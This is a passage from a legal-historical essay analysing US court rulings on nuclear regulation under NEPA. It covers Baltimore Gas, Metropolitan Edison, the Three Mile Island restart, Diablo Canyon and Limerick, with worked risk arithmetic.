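Bazelon thought it more likely that the NRC had meant the zero as a way to divide the work, with the commissioners considering the risk themselves and telling the boards to ignore it. He had no objection to that in principle, and he described several lawful ways to do it. The NRC could assess the risk of a leak and have every board count it in the same way. It could find that some general benefit of nuclear power outweighed the risk, and have the boards ignore both. Or it could enter the worst reasonably foreseeable case, as it apparently had for the gases, and let the boards ask whether the plant was worth building even then. The NRC had done none of these for buried waste. It had considered the risk "in a vacuum" and then excluded it without finding it insignificant or outweighed, so the risk never counted against any reactor at any stage.

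The NRC objected that Bazelon wanted it to put a number on something unquantifiable. When he voted against a rehearing, he replied that he had said nothing about numbers and had asked only that the risk be able to affect the decision.

Judge George Clifton Edwards, visiting from another circuit, gave Bazelon his majority. Edwards wrote separately in *Natural Resources Defense Council* because he suspected that the table's "naked figures and enigmatic footnotes" contained more problems. He disagreed with Bazelon only about cost. The NRC had left out the cost of guarding the waste for between 10,000 and 250,000 years, and Edwards thought this undermined its finding that disposal was affordable.

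The third judge, Malcolm Wilkey, dissented in *Natural Resources Defense Council*. He thought the question was whether the NRC had good reason to use zero, not whether zero was exactly right. All the figures in the table rested on assumptions and predictions. He accused Bazelon of inventing a new kind of environmental cost. Wilkey argued that every forecast is uncertain, and that an agency required to weigh each uncertainty as a separate cost would never finish. More research might quantify the risk, but someone would still have to decide whether to accept it, and Congress had given that decision to the NRC.

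Wilkey also pointed out that Bazelon accepted the NRC's forecast of disposal costs but did not give the same leeway to its forecast that disposal would work. This is less inconsistent than it seems, because Bazelon mainly objected that the NRC had left an admitted risk out of its decisions, and he expressly did not decide whether the second forecast was reasonable.

Wilkey's argument about the size of the risk is weaker. A lawyer for the challengers had said that random drilling might cause a leak once every 2,500 years. Wilkey answered that this was a smaller risk than the lawyer's chance of dying from influenza on a given day, which had never stopped him from making plans. But almost any long-lasting hazard looks negligible when measured by the day. Over 250,000 years, one leak every 2,500 years means about 100 leaks, each of which might harm many people.

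Wilkey was more careful about when an agency should receive deference. In his view, judges should examine an agency's predictions as closely as any other fact if it presents them as hard fact and hides its assumptions. If the agency instead presents them as judgments and discloses its assumptions and doubts, judges should give it the greater latitude they allow for policy choices. He thought the NRC qualified for that latitude because it had been candid about its assumptions and doubts.

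### The Supreme Court reverses again

McChesney (1983), in *Vermont Yankee Revisited*, counted some 90 construction permits and operating licences issued since 1974 whose legal status was uncertain until the Supreme Court decided the appeal. On 6 June 1983 the Court upheld the rule 8–0, with Justice Lewis Powell taking no part.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1983), in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc*, agreed with Bazelon that an agency must let every significant environmental risk count in its decision, but they disagreed about what the NRC had decided. Bazelon could find no ruling that the risk was insignificant, while O'Connor understood the NRC to have determined that the uncertainties were too small to change the outcome of any individual licence. The commissioners' own wording in 1979 was close to this but less firm. They had written that the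 boards would gain nothing by weighing the question again, and that entering zero did not make the table as a whole much less cautious. O'Connor's reading narrowed the case, because if the NRC had made such a determination, the Court had only to ask whether it was arbitrary. She gave three reasons for concluding that it was not.

Justice O'Connor began with the assumption's limited purpose. The NRC was not using it to choose a site or a method of disposal. Other programmes did that, and in a separate "waste confidence" proceeding the NRC was examining whether anyone could dispose of the waste safely. An approximation can be good enough for one use and useless for another, but the NRC was using this one to license reactors, which is the decision that creates the waste. Timothy Atkeson, for NRDC, told the justices that the boards were the only part of the NRC that reviewed the impact statement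 for an actual plant, so if they could not consider the risk, nobody would consider it for a particular reactor. The government replied that the commissioners were watching the general question and could stop all licensing. The strength of that reply depends on how seriously the commissioners examined the question, and the waste confidence proceeding was still under way when Wilkey relied on it in 1982.

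O'Connor drew support from two commissioners who had been unhappy with the zero-release assumption but did not think it would distort licensing. Peter Bradford accepted it as a responsible working assumption because it did not seem to affect how cautious the table was overall. Victor Gilinsky thought it "virtually inconceivable" that the table would determine whether a plant got its licence, and "naive" to think it could tip the balance for some plants and not for others.

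This helps the NRC on the narrow question. But Gilinsky also said that the NRC should ask openly whether it ought to license any reactors, given the waste problem, and should not hide its answer behind a table of numbers. If the risk is large enough to matter only for the whole programme, a rule for individual plants is a poor place to settle that question. Bazelon had made much the same complaint when he said the risk was never weighed in any balance.

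### When caution in one line can offset optimism in another

O'Connor's second reason was that zero was only one figure in a table designed to overstate the harm. The NRC had assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape during the 6 to 20 years before workers sealed the repository. She thought that overestimate could reasonably offset a possible underestimate of what might escape afterwards.

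A hypothetical example shows when this works. Suppose the table implies that the gases from one year of a reactor's operation will kill one person, but the true figure is 0.4 because some of the gas stays in place. Suppose also that the waste from that year would kill 20 people if the repository failed. The expected deaths depend on the chance of failure.

| Expected deaths per reactor-year | Implied by the table | True figure if the chance of failure is 1 in 100 | True figure if the chance of failure is 1 in 10 |
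|---|---|---|---|
| Gases before sealing | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Leaks after sealing | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

If the chance of failure is 1 in 100, the table still overstates the harm, but at 1 in 10 the true figure is more than twice what the table implies. The overestimate for the gases is 0.6 deaths, which offsets the missing entry only if the chance of failure is below 0.6 ÷ 20, or 3 per cent. Judging whether the offset is large enough therefore requires an estimate of the risk that the zero leaves out. The NRC's staff had made such estimates, and almost any offset would be enough if those estimates were right, but the dispute was about what to do in case they were wrong.

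Even when the averages balance, they can hide the size of the worst outcome. Suppose 100 reactors run for 30 years and send their waste to one repository. The table implies 3,000 deaths over those 3,000 reactor-years. If the repository has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the expected number is 1,800, so the table overstates the average. The actual total would be 1,200 deaths from the gases if the repository holds, or 61,200 deaths if it fails. Overstating the harm from the gases does not reduce the second figure, and a person deciding whether to build the reactors might care more about that figure than about the average.

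The harms also occur at different times. The gases escape within a couple of decades, while many of the people who used the electricity are still alive. A leak might harm people thousands of years later who never benefited from the electricity. Comparing these harms requires deciding how much a distant death should count. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, 20 deaths a thousand years from now count for about a thousandth of a death today, and with no discounting they count for 20. A reader could not tell from a table in curies how much weight the NRC had given to distant deaths.

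Strauss told the justices at oral argument that the NRC did not think the gases would have a major effect on health, even if all of them escaped. This makes the offset look smaller still. An overestimate can never be larger than the entry it belongs to, so if the whole entry represents little harm, exaggerating it does little to offset the harm from a bad leak. It would be enough to cover the negligible leaks the staff expected, but in that case the zero-release assumption hardly needed an offset.

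### "At the frontiers of science"

O'Connor's third reason led to the term "super deference". She wrote that the NRC was "making predictions, within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science". When a court reviews that kind of determination, rather than a simple finding of fact, it "must generally be at its most deferential".

Bazelon had used nearly the same phrase in 1976, and so had Judge Tamm, in a passage that Wilkey quoted in his dissent. Where a rule depends on policy, on an assessment of risks or on predictions "on the frontiers of scientific knowledge", judges would ask for "adequate reasons and explanations" but not for the formal findings that follow a trial. This describes the kind of justification an agency must offer, and does not obviously mean that judges should examine that justification less closely, though many readers have taken O'Connor's sentence that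 way.

O'Connor cited two passages in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the *Benzene* case, as authority. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit because the agency had not first shown a significant risk at the old one. On the page O'Connor cited, however, the plurality said that courts should allow some leeway for findings at the frontiers of scientific knowledge. It added that the agency could use conservative assumptions about carcinogens, and so risk protecting workers too much rather than too little, if reputable scientific opinion supported those assumptions. The other passage comes from the dissent of Justice Thurgood Marshall, who would have upheld the stricter limit. He argued that judges are badly placed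 to resolve the factual questions behind a decision to act under uncertainty.

The citation supports leeway for a regulator that wanted to guard against a harm it could not measure well. The NRC had instead used its leeway to tell its boards to assume that the harm would not happen. If a regulator is too cautious, companies pay for precautions that nobody needed, but if it is too optimistic, people may fall ill, and in this case nobody could easily get the waste back. O'Connor did not discuss this difference. The best defence of the citation is probably that the table as a whole was cautious even though this line was not. The third reason would then depend on the second, and have the same problems of setting one harm against another.

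It is also unclear how much the passage contributed to the result. No party seriously challenged the NRC's view that the probabilities favoured zero release. O'Connor wrote that no one suggested the uncertainties were trivial, or that the effects would be insignificant if the assumption proved seriously wrong. The parties disagreed about whether an agency that admits to a risk may leave it out of its licensing decisions, and expertise in salt geology does not help much with that question. O'Connor ended by calling the assumption "a policy judgment". An agency may deserve deference on policy too, but because Congress gave it the choice rather than because of its scientific expertise.

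### What the ruling did not decide

O'Connor kept the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test, and the Court did not hold that an agency may ignore a risk because the science is difficult. She found the "sheer volume" of the proceedings impressive, but she gave far more weight to the NRC's published explanation, which described how water might enter the repository through faulting, a meteor strike or human intrusion. When she asked Atkeson at oral argument whether the NRC had considered the relevant evidence, he answered that on the whole it had, and that it had identified all the major areas of uncertainty. After those concessions, NRDC could hardly argue that the NRC had overlooked something. An agency that had never studied the question, or had concealed its doubts, could rely on the decision much less.

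The Court upheld the assumption for use in licensing reactors. It did not find that buried waste would stay where it was, and it did not approve any disposal site.

The justices were less comfortable with where the NRC had put its warnings. Anyone who read a reactor's impact statement would find Table S-3 and some references, but would have to look up other documents to learn that the NRC had doubts. Justice John Paul Stevens told Strauss that his own short account of the risks was a lot plainer to a layman than anything in the table. Strauss agreed, but said that anyone interested would know where to look. McChesney reports that both courts were concerned about this, but neither struck the rule down for it.

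McChesney found it troubling that the NRC could deal so briefly with such a large uncertainty, but thought the decision hard to fault. NEPA does not say how much weight an agency should give an uncertainty, and a court that set the weight would come close to making the agency's decision for it. McChesney suggested that if Congress rewrote the Act, it might require agencies to address uncertainties more fully when the risks are greater.

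## The Three Mile Island restart (1979 to 1985): does public fear of an accident count?

In *Baltimore Gas*, nobody doubted that leaking waste would harm the environment, and the dispute was about how the NRC had treated that risk. In another nuclear case decided a few weeks earlier, residents said that fear of an accident was itself making them ill, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether NEPA covers that kind of harm at all. The case was part of a six-year fight over a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania.

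### Why the undamaged reactor stayed shut

The Metropolitan Edison Company ran two reactors at Three Mile Island, on the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg. On 28 March 1979 an accident badly damaged Unit 2. The Supreme Court later wrote that no dangerous radiation escaped, but the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and many other residents left for several days. A presidential commission concluded that the accident's main health effect appeared to be on the mental health of local people and the plant's workers.

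Unit 1 was shut down for refuelling at the time. The accident did not damage it, but it had the same operator as Unit 2, a similar design and some of the same facilities. On 2 July the NRC ordered the company to keep Unit 1 shut until after a public hearing, because the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the unit could run safely. A company can normally contest such an order before it takes effect, but the NRC made this one effective at once. In August the agency set up a licensing board to hear evidence about the plant's safety and management. The commissioners had not decided whether the board could also consider psychological distress, and they invited briefs on this.

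People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), an association of residents, responded that restarting Unit 1 would cause severe psychological distress. Members already suffered from anxiety, helplessness, skin rashes, aggravated ulcers and muscular problems, and they could not recover while a second accident remained possible. PANE also claimed that the restart would harm community life, and wrote of people trapped in "disintegrating and dying communities". Residents had lost confidence in local institutions during the accident, and PANE expected the restart to keep away the doctors, teachers and businesses that a town needs.

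The licensing board advised the commissioners to consider the distress under NEPA, so that the NRC could look for ways to reduce it. With one of the five seats vacant, the commissioners split two to two in December 1980. John Ahearne thought the NRC could best calm people by making sure the plant was safe. Joseph Hendrie wrote that Congress had chosen to have nuclear power "even if it makes some people uneasy". Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford voted to hear the evidence, and Bradford pointed out that no other agency had the authority to act on it. The tie kept the evidence out. In September 1981 a new chairman, Nunzio Palladino, made the vote three to two against PANE but gave no reasons, so the NRC never agreed on why it was excluding the evidence.

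### The D.C. Circuit rules for the residents

PANE sued, and in January 1982 the D.C. Circuit barred the NRC from restarting Unit 1 until it had studied the residents' claims. The court lifted that order in April, after the company found corrosion in the plant's steam generators that would delay the restart anyway. The court issued its opinions in May, in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982).

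Judge Wright, who had written *Calvert Cliffs*, held that NEPA covers effects on health, including psychological health. The NRC objected that nobody could measure distress reliably. Wright answered that NEPA requires agencies to develop ways of considering values that nobody has yet quantified, so they may not ignore such values.

Other courts had refused to treat neighbours' fears of a jail or a public housing project as environmental effects. Wright distinguished those cases as disputes about social opinions or property values, whereas PANE alleged a medical condition that followed a traumatic accident and came with physical symptoms. He required the NRC only to decide whether it had significant new information about psychological health, not to prepare a new impact statement, and the court would uphold any reasonable answer.

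Judge Wilkey, who had dissented in the waste case a few weeks earlier, argued that Wright had confused two causes of illness. When an agency sprays a toxic herbicide, the herbicide itself may make people ill, but PANE's members would be ill from fear of the plant, and might be just as ill if it were perfectly safe. Wright's view would therefore require the NRC to study how people perceived a risk as well as how large it was. Wilkey thought this would let an interest group in effect repeal an act of Congress "if it could whip up sufficient hysteria".

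Wilkey also doubted that Wright could confine the ruling to Three Mile Island. Someone living near a prison may have good reason to be afraid, and may suffer as much as someone living near a reactor. If illness from fear counts as a health effect, it should count at every reactor, whether or not an accident has happened there. Opponents had already raised psychological stress in four other licensing cases since December 1981. In one, a North Carolina student group complained that worry about a nearby plant would distract its members from their studies. Wilkey added that keeping reactors shut also harms people, since about 150 American coal miners died at work each year.

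PANE had also argued that the Atomic Energy Act's phrase "health and safety of the public" included psychological health. Judge Carl McGowan, who had joined Wright on NEPA, sided with Wilkey on this question. The two judges deferred to the NRC's view that Congress had meant only the physical hazards of radiation. After *Loper Bright*, a court would have to decide for itself what the phrase means.

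### The Supreme Court's chain of causes

The government and the company appealed only the NEPA ruling, and in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983) all nine justices of the US Supreme Court voted to reverse it. Justice Rehnquist wrote the opinion. He accepted, as both sides did, that NEPA can cover effects on psychological health. But NEPA requires agencies to study *environmental* effects, which Rehnquist took to mean effects of a change in the physical world, and he thought Wright had overlooked this limit.

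He gave the example of a federal rule that makes hospitals meet very strict standards. Some hospitals close, the rest become expensive, and people die for lack of care. Although the rule caused these deaths, NEPA does not require anyone to study them, because they do not result from a change in the physical environment.

NEPA also does not cover every harm that would not have happened without a physical change to the environment. People in Harrisburg have relatives elsewhere who may become ill from worrying about the plant, and Rehnquist thought it obvious that the NRC need not study the effects on those relatives. He concluded that NEPA requires "a reasonably close causal relationship" between the physical change and the harm. He compared this to proximate cause, the rule in accident law that a person is not liable for every remote result of a careless act. In both fields, he wrote, judges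 have to draw a manageable line based on the law's purpose.

Rehnquist then applied the test to Unit 1. Running the reactor would release low-level radiation, put warm water into the Susquehanna and create fog from the cooling towers. The NRC had studied all of these, and it had also studied the risk of an accident. PANE's harm lay further along a chain:

1. The NRC allows the reactor to run.
2. The running reactor creates a risk of an accident.
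3. Residents perceive that risk.
4. The perception makes some of them ill.

Rehnquist wrote that a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world". He reasoned that because the illness depended on the risk and on people's perception of it, the causal chain from the restart to the illness was too long for NEPA to cover. In the opinion's best-known sentence, he wrote that NEPA does not require agencies "to evaluate the effects of risk *qua* risk", meaning the effects of the risk itself when no accident has happened.

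The reasoning is a little awkward. Rehnquist called the risk of an accident an "effect" of running the plant, then said it was not an effect on the physical environment. The decision depended on one of the links in PANE's causal chain being a state of mind, since he could not have rested it on the number of links alone. A chemical that seeps into groundwater, collects in fish and poisons the people who eat them passes through as many steps, and nobody doubts that NEPA covers it.

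Rehnquist gave practical reasons for drawing this line. To study fear, the NRC and other agencies would need psychiatric expertise they did not otherwise need, and might have less time for the land, air and water that NEPA protects. They would also have to distinguish people made ill by the risk from people made ill by their dislike of the decision, and he doubted that anyone could do this. In his view, the place for general objections to federal policy was "the political process, and not NEPA."

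The harm PANE claimed was unusually severe and followed a real accident, but Rehnquist held that neither fact brought it under NEPA. He reasoned that severity does not make a harm environmental, and that NEPA covers the future effects of future actions, not the aftermath of past ones.

### Illness from an accident and illness from fear

A footnote largely limits the ruling to PANE's claim. Rehnquist wrote that it is "an entirely different case" when someone asks an agency to consider the effects of an accident if one occurred. The NRC had considered those effects for Unit 1 in its original 1972 impact statement and in its review before the restart. The decision therefore does not excuse an agency from considering the deaths, illnesses and contaminated land that a meltdown might cause. The footnote does not settle how unlikely an accident must be before an agency may ignore it. That question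 came up in later cases, and some courts used the causation test to decide whether NEPA covers terrorist attacks on nuclear plants.

The line can produce strange results. Suppose that accidents at a reactor would cause an expected 0.1 illnesses a year, and that worry about the reactor makes 50 neighbours ill every year. The NRC would study the accident risk but could ignore the illnesses from worry, although they are 500 times as many and occur even without an accident.

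The main objection to the decision is that fear of an accident can cause real illness, such as an ulcer, even if no accident happens, and that the people who become ill did not choose to live with the risk. Rehnquist accepted that stress from risk can seriously damage health, and he expressly declined to belittle the residents' fears. But he answered that NEPA is not a general health law, and that an agency could not tell a genuine injury from political opposition.

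The part of that answer about sorting the claims is weaker. PANE said that doctors could diagnose the condition with standard tests, and courts award damages for psychological injury. Wilkey's better reply was that the NRC would need to predict how much *extra* illness the restart would cause, which is much harder than diagnosing a patient. But the D.C. Circuit had asked only for a reasonable judgment about whether the problem was significant, and regulators make rougher predictions than that about reactors.

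The worry that such claims would have no clear limit is more persuasive. How much people fear a plant depends partly on publicity, so both its opponents and its owners could affect the result. The January order also showed that merely requiring a study could keep a reactor shut. But a court could have limited that requirement to places where an accident had already happened, as Wright tried to do. Wilkey called that limit illogical, and Rehnquist found no basis for it in NEPA.

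Justice Brennan joined the opinion and clarified the boundary in a short concurrence. He distinguished illness caused by a perception of risk from illness caused by "the direct sensory impact" of a physical change. On that view, NEPA could cover illness caused by the noise of a new plant, but not illness caused by fear that the plant will explode.

### A ruling about the statute, not the science

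The NRC won this case in the same spring as *Baltimore Gas*, but here Rehnquist interpreted the statute himself rather than deferring to an expert prediction. The NRC had made no finding about how ill the residents would become, and the commissioners had never agreed on a reading of NEPA that he could have deferred to. Even if the NRC had found that the restart would certainly give a thousand people ulcers, NEPA would not have required it to consider them.

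The two rulings therefore protect an agency in different ways. After *Baltimore Gas*, an agency must still study an environmental risk and explain its conclusion, and it can lose in court if it does this badly. *Metropolitan Edison* removes some harms from the agency's duties, so there is no explanation for a court to review. This exemption applies only under NEPA. Another statute may cover fear, and Congress can amend NEPA, as Rehnquist noted. The Supreme Court relied on the causation test again in *Seven County* (2025), a railway case.

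### Cheating, false records and new managers

Unit 1 stayed closed after the ruling because the licensing board still had to consider questions about the company. The NRC had expected about 60 days of hearings and a decision within eleven months. The board sat for 155 days, and the transcript of testimony and argument was about 33,000 pages long.

In August 1981 the board found the management acceptable but left open whether operators had cheated on their licensing exams. After a separate hearing on the cheating, it added conditions and again approved the restart. A worse problem came from Unit 2. Harold Hartman, who had worked in its control room, said that before the accident operators had falsified tests of how much cooling water was leaking from the reactor system, to hide leakage above the legal limit. In February 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge over the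 tests and no contest to six more.

By then a new company, GPU Nuclear, had taken over the plant. It had the same corporate parent as Metropolitan Edison, but eight of its twelve senior officers had joined the group after the accident. Unit 1 was to have 915 full-time staff, up from 315 under Metropolitan Edison. The NRC's staff reported in July 1984 that they would probably have found Metropolitan Edison unfit if they had known about its conduct in time, but that they considered GPU Nuclear acceptable.

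The NRC's appeal board wanted more hearings on the falsified tests and other matters, including a message that Herman Dieckamp, the parent company's president, had sent to a congressman shortly after the accident. Critics disputed the message's truthfulness. In February 1985 the commissioners overruled the appeal board on the tests. They reasoned that if nobody responsible for the falsification now held an important job at Unit 1, the falsification no longer had any bearing on whether Unit 1 was safe. To make sure of this, they barred Unit 2's former operators from such jobs without special permission. They exempted Michael Ross, the manager of operations at Unit 1. Investigators had cleared him, and the licensing board had described him as perhaps the most important person there for public safety.

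On 29 May 1985 the commissioners voted four to one to let the reactor run. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985) explained that the law required the agency to lift an emergency shutdown after resolving the concerns behind it. Management questions about Dieckamp's message and operator training were still pending, but the majority did not think either cast serious doubt on safety. James Asselstine, who dissented, had wanted broader hearings on the managers' integrity, according to press reports collected in *Island Updates* (1985) by Three Mile Island Alert, a local opposition group. A newspaper comment of the time, *NRC's decision on TMI*, complained that the agency had never finished its own investigation of the falsified records.

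The vote also tested Rehnquist's advice to use the political process. The Christian Science Monitor's *Decision to restart reactor at Three Mile Island is symbolic win* (1985) reported that Pennsylvania's governor and both its senators had asked the NRC to wait for more hearings. Local voters had rejected the restart by a wide margin in a referendum, but Three Mile Island Alert, which opposed the restart, acknowledged in *Shocking Disregard* that the result was not binding. Congress had made the NRC independent so that it could resist such pressure, and residents could therefore win the support of their governor and senators without stopping the restart.

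### The Third Circuit and the return to service

Pennsylvania, Three Mile Island Alert, the Union of Concerned Scientists and a local couple, Norman and Marjorie Aamodt, took the NRC to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, and lost in August 1985. Judge Walter Stapleton wrote the opinion, *In re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* (1985).

The challengers argued that the Atomic Energy Act entitled them to a further hearing on the new evidence. Stapleton held that the NRC was only lifting a suspension, which gave the company no more authority than it had before the accident, and was not amending a licence, which might have required a hearing. He also held that courts should rarely force an agency to reopen a closed record. In deciding whether to reopen one, the NRC considered whether the request was timely, whether it raised a significant safety issue and whether the new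 evidence might have changed the result. Stapleton found that the agency had applied this test reasonably.

Stapleton did correct the NRC's claim that it had relied only on the formal hearing record, since it had given significant weight to the company's reorganisation, which the licensing board had never examined. He excused this because nobody disputed that the staff had changed and because the hearings had given the challengers ample opportunity to question the executives who remained. The challengers also suspected that Ross must have known about the false tests, since he had a reputation as a "stickler for details". Stapleton thought this inference was possible but not necessary, so he left the matter to the NRC.

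This part of the case had little to do with frontier science. Whether managers lied is the sort of question that judges and juries decide every day, and cross-examination is a good way to answer it. The court deferred mainly because the NRC had already heard so much evidence and had a reasonable explanation for not hearing more. The court might well have ruled differently if the same managers had still been in charge.

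Stapleton did use *Baltimore Gas* against the Aamodts, who claimed that the 1979 accident had released more radiation than the NRC believed. He quoted Justice O'Connor's statement that courts must be "at [their] most deferential" towards "this kind of scientific determination", but left out the earlier sentence showing that she was referring to predictions. The amount of radiation released in 1979 was a fact about the past, though hard to establish. Two years after the Supreme Court announced this extra deference for predictions, a lower court was already extending it to past events.

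In September the full Third Circuit voted ten to two against rehearing the case, but it kept the plant shut for a few more days so that the challengers could go to the Supreme Court, as the Los Angeles Times' *Power Plant Restart OKd* reported. Unit 1 returned to service later that year.

Unit 1 ran until September 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. Constellation, which now owns it, plans to restart it in 2027 as the Crane Clean Energy Center. World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026) reports that by late September the NRC had found no significant environmental impact and was still considering the company's requests for an exemption and three licence amendments.

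## Diablo Canyon and Limerick: may a regulator leave out remote accidents?

*Metropolitan Edison* left open how unlikely an accident must be before an agency may decline to study it. Some limit has to exist, since no regulator can study every possible accident. Between 1984 and 2009, federal courts reviewed several cases in which the NRC had refused to examine a scenario at all, either because it thought the scenario was very unlikely or because it thought nobody could estimate the probability.

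### An earthquake in the middle of an accident

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started building the Diablo Canyon plant, on the California coast near San Luis Obispo, believing that the nearest significant fault was 18 to 20 miles away. A few years later, companies exploring for oil offshore found the Hosgri Fault within three miles of the site. The AEC let construction continue but ordered a new study of the design. In June 1981 the NRC's appeal board approved the plant as able to withstand an earthquake of magnitude 7.5, the strongest it expected there. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984), the NRC licensed low-power tests that September, and within a week it came out that designers had reversed some of the blueprints. The NRC suspended the licence, and engineers spent more than two million hours rechecking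 and modifying the plant.

The lawsuit was about emergency plans. After Three Mile Island, the NRC adopted a rule against licensing any reactor without "reasonable assurance" of adequate protective measures in an emergency. A local group, the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted a hearing on whether the plans would work if an earthquake had blocked the roads and cut the telephone lines. The NRC refused in 1984, reasoning that the plant would survive any earthquake up to magnitude 7.5 and that a stronger one was extremely unlikely. It also reasoned that an unrelated accident would hardly ever coincide with an earthquake strong enough to disrupt the response, and that plans made for fog and heavy rain would help somewhat after an earthquake too.

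A D.C. Circuit panel accepted this by two votes to one on 31 December 1984. The full court reheard the case and upheld the NRC in 1986 by five votes to four. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986), Judge Robert Bork relied mainly on the rule that courts must accept an agency's reading of its own regulation unless the text plainly contradicts it. (The Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *Kisor v. Wilkie* in 2019.) Words such as "reasonable" and "adequate" gave the NRC wide discretion. Bork also used arithmetic to show that leaving earthquakes out was not arbitrary.

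### What the arithmetic assumes

Bork put the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the chance of an earthquake big enough to be of concern at 1 in 275 a year at most. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both in the same year is 1 in 27.5 million. The chance of that happening at some point in a 40-year operating life is 1 in 687,500. The chance that both fall in the same week is 52 times smaller, or about 1 in 36 million.

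Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if neither event makes the other more likely. Suppose instead that an earthquake of that size has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a release. The chance of both over 40 years is then 40 × 1/275 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 6,900, which is 5,200 times Bork's figure. Even if the earthquake has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a release, the result is 52 times his figure. Coincidence is the larger danger only if the earthquake's chance of causing a release is below 1 in 5.2 million, the chance of an unrelated accident in any given week.

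Bork left out the possibility of an earthquake causing an accident because the NRC had found the design strong enough and the challengers had not contested that finding on appeal. The 1984 panel had rated the chance of such an accident as zero, and even its dissenter, Judge Patricia Wald, thought the record supported the NRC on that point. This is fair as a matter of procedure, but because the plant's designers had once reversed the blueprints, an estimate of zero requires a great deal of confidence in the plant.

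Wald wrote the dissent in 1986 too. She argued that the NRC had adopted its emergency rule because Three Mile Island had shown that good design may fail, so it could not cite good design as a reason not to plan. For the same reason, she thought Bork had calculated the wrong probability. Emergency planners assume that an accident has happened and ask what else may go wrong. On Bork's figures, the chance of a sizeable earthquake in the week of an unrelated accident is about 1 in 14,000. But if each such earthquake had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a release, more than a quarter of all accidents would involve an earthquake.

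The two judges also disagreed about how often earthquakes occur in the area. Bork put the chance of an earthquake of any size at about 1 in 50 a year, based on a published history that listed four at or near San Luis Obispo since 1830. Wald cited an exhibit in the record that predicted 45 earthquakes of magnitude 5 in the area over fifty years. The sources may have covered different areas. Nobody had established how strong an earthquake must be to disrupt an evacuation, because the licensing board had refused all evidence on the subject. The board admitted part of a report on evacuation times by PG&E's consultant only with every reference to earthquakes blacked out.

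The NRC said it considered only "frequently occurring" natural events, but it never said how frequent an event had to be. Wald found that the NRC had considered severe blizzards, a once-in-a-century flood, and volcanic ash from Mount St Helens. Bork answered that any line will have similar cases on either side of it, and that Wald herself would let the NRC ignore earthquakes above magnitude 7.5. He also pointed out that dense fog occurs at Diablo Canyon about 88 days a year.

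Bork was probably right that a pure coincidence did not deserve a hearing. But Wald noted that the commissioners had never done his calculation, and under *State Farm* a court should judge an agency by the reasons it gave at the time. The NRC had also kept the evidence out, which compares poorly with *Baltimore Gas*, where it had studied how waste might escape and published its doubts.

The challengers had also obtained transcripts of a closed meeting at which the commissioners discussed earthquakes, and they asked the court to add these to the record as proof of misconduct. Bork and three colleagues wanted independent evidence of bad faith first, and would not "examine the transcripts to determine if we may examine the transcripts". Judge Abner Mikva, the fifth vote, compared this to a bank that lends only to people who do not need loans. He would have accepted an allegation with strong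 support in the record, sworn statements and specific references to the transcripts, but thought the challengers had not come close to meeting that standard. The four dissenters did not decide the question, so Bork's stricter test did not have a majority.

The NRC then dropped the idea of changing its emergency rules to cover earthquakes, citing the court's decision among its reasons (NRC, *Issue 88 Earthquakes and Emergency Planning*).

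### Limerick and the duty to look for improvements

For most of the 1970s, the NRC and its predecessor, the AEC, also left core meltdowns out of environmental impact statements. The AEC sorted accidents into nine classes and judged the worst, Class Nine, too improbable to discuss. The D.C. Circuit upheld this in 1975, in a case where nobody had challenged the estimate of low probability. Three years later, a review group commissioned by the NRC could not tell whether the official probability estimates were too high or too low, and thought that the stated margins of error were much too small. The group could discover this only because there were estimates to review. After Three Mile Island, the NRC decided in 1980 that future impact statements must cover severe accidents.

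The Limerick plant stands 25 miles from Philadelphia. A citizens' group, Limerick Ecology Action, argued that the NRC must also study design changes that would make a severe accident less harmful. One candidate was a filtered vent, which releases steam and gas from the containment building through a filter before the pressure can burst the building. Some European countries had begun to accept the idea. The NRC refused to consider such changes at Limerick. It cited a 1985 policy statement in which it had concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk and that individual licensing cases were the wrong place to discuss severe accidents.

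On 28 February 1989 the Third Circuit sent the case back in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*. Judge Edward Becker (1989) first rejected the NRC's claim that a safety decision under the Atomic Energy Act made study under NEPA unnecessary. NEPA requires agencies to comply "to the fullest extent possible", and according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the court found nothing in the Atomic Energy Act that overrides it. The two laws have different requirements, so a plant can be safe enough to license and still lack a cheap improvement that would save lives in an accident.

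Becker accepted that under *Baltimore Gas* the NRC could have settled the question for all plants by making a rule. But the NRC had relied on a policy statement, which only announces how an agency intends to act. The statement gave almost no reasoning, and it addressed safety under the Atomic Energy Act rather than the environmental value of better designs. The NRC had also never found that the risk of a severe accident was remote and speculative. Its case would have been much stronger with such a finding and evidence to support it.

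The NRC also seemed inconsistent in how it used risk estimates. In 1983 it set a goal that the chance of a large core melt at each plant should be below 1 in 10,000 a year, but declined to make the goal binding because the estimates were too uncertain to verify. Two years later it apparently relied on the same kind of estimate to conclude that existing plants were safe enough. Commissioner James Asselstine dissented from the 1985 statement, arguing that such estimates could not support that much confidence.

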